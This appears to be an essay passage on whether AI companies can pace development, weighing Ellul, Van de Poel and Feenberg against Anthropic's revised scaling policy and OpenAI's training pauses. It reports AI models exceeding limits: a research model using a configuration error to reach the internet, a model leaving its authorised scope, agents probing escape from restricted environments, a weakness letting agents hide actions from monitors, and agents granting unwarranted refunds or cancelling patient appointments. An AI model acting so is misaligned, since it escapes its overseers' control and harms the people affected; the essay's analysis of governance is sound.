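GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with narrower ones. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy's reason is that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest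 protections would set the pace".

This case illustrates Ellul's view well, since a company gave up a precaution it thought desirable because its rivals might not take the same one. Yet according to the policy, this situation had not arisen, so Anthropic was acting on an expectation about its rivals. Van de Poel warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, as when people argue for spending heavily on AI because competitors will do so. The change was also somebody's decision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person who had pushed for the change accepts "significant responsibility" and points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

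Whether competition leaves a company any choice depends on what it gains by carrying on while its rival pauses. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. If carrying on while the rival pauses is worth 4, carrying on is better whatever the rival does, so neither company will pause, which is close to Ellul's view. If it is worth only 2, because an unsafe lead is less attractive than a shared pause, a company does better by pausing whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause too. The obstacle is then mistrust, which inspection can reduce.

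Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think the companies are in the second situation. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was not asking for a halt. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

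The head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wanted the industry to slow down, but most of his three-step plan depended on other companies and governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to taking only one step alone, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other steps need agreement between companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, endorsed the call but expected research to continue, with companies perhaps withholding some of what it produced.

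In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies. He objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei's motives don't affect whether he is right about the risks, but they are a good reason not to let him set the pace.

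OpenAI did suspend some training for two weeks in the summer, Axios reported in August. In September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

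These decisions show that a single company can stop for a short time, contrary to the claim that nobody can, but they are weaker evidence against Ellul than they seem. The September pause lasted less than two weeks. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so caution and commercial interest may have favoured the same decision. OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, so that it could fix the flaws they found. This resembles the pattern in Ellul's example of waste-disposal units. METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified this.

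A company would give better evidence of choice by giving up a substantial lead, or withholding a profitable model that worked as intended, because of the risk to other people. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor the shelved release clearly qualifies, and Anthropic has so far only promised to delay while it is ahead.

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risks depend on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. His view is nearly the opposite of Ellul's, though it is compatible with the belief that one company cannot slow the industry by itself. People at a company can stop a training run, but nobody has yet shown that people can set the pace of the industry. The obstacles so far have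 been social: competition, mistrust and the lack of an agreement.

Van de Poel's position fits this record better than Ellul's. He accepts that technologies become hard to change, but attributes this at least partly to organisations, economic pressures and the distribution of power. He recommends delaying a society's dependence on a new technology and using the time for small, supervised trials like those for new drugs. A year or two of slower progress would be useful mainly if companies and governments used it for such trials.

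### What Feenberg would change

Feenberg's own position is that technology is "not a destiny but a scene of struggle". Designs embody values, but people can contest those designs. He uses the term *technical codes* for the rules through which powerful groups build their interests into procedures and devices, often so thoroughly that the result looks like plain engineering. The benchmarks and selection rules of a self-modifying system are good candidates, because they determine which versions are kept and users rarely see them.

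Feenberg would probably ask who took part in choosing the objectives. In the hospital example, the software house rewarded its agent for speed, and the patients who lost 200 appointments had no say. Wider participation also makes omissions easier to find. If twenty people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing that an objective leaves out something important, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Twenty engineers from the same office do not notice things independently, so adding receptionists and patients would help more than adding the same number of engineers.

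He would also question whether safety requires as much sacrifice as people assume. He thinks many supposedly unavoidable trade-offs result from designs that somebody could change. The permission experiments give this view some support, since full testing kept every program correct and preserved most of the savings in running costs, not counting the tests themselves.

Outsiders would have to be able to challenge the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in a benchmark that expert reviewers had approved, and further faults may be found sooner if more people can look. Amodei's evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. Feenberg would want the people affected to help choose those practices, since an evaluator who confirms that a company applies its test correctly may never ask whether it is the right test.

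Selection rules, which determine things like whether a system rescores its old programs and what it runs when every candidate fails, get the least attention of the three. Engineers tend to treat them as routine details, but they can keep a program in use after it is known to fail. They are also a convenient place for public control. A hospital's staff could not vote on each of several hundred edits, but they could decide once that the agent must pause whenever no version passes the safety tests.

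Feenberg's approach needs one addition for systems that modify themselves. He expects to find somebody's interests behind a design. That fits Moses's bridges, if Winner is right about them, and may fit a model that flatters its maker, but it fits the customer service agent less well. The agent's habit of granting unreasonable refunds worked against the firm that ran it, and the customers who gained had no part in designing the agent. Examining the original design would not have revealed the habit, because the agent acquired it later. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg describes his later work as the study of specific designs and the public controversies they provoke. When an agent rewrites itself, the specific design is whichever version is running at the time, so people who want to contest it need access to the stored versions and the right to test them again.
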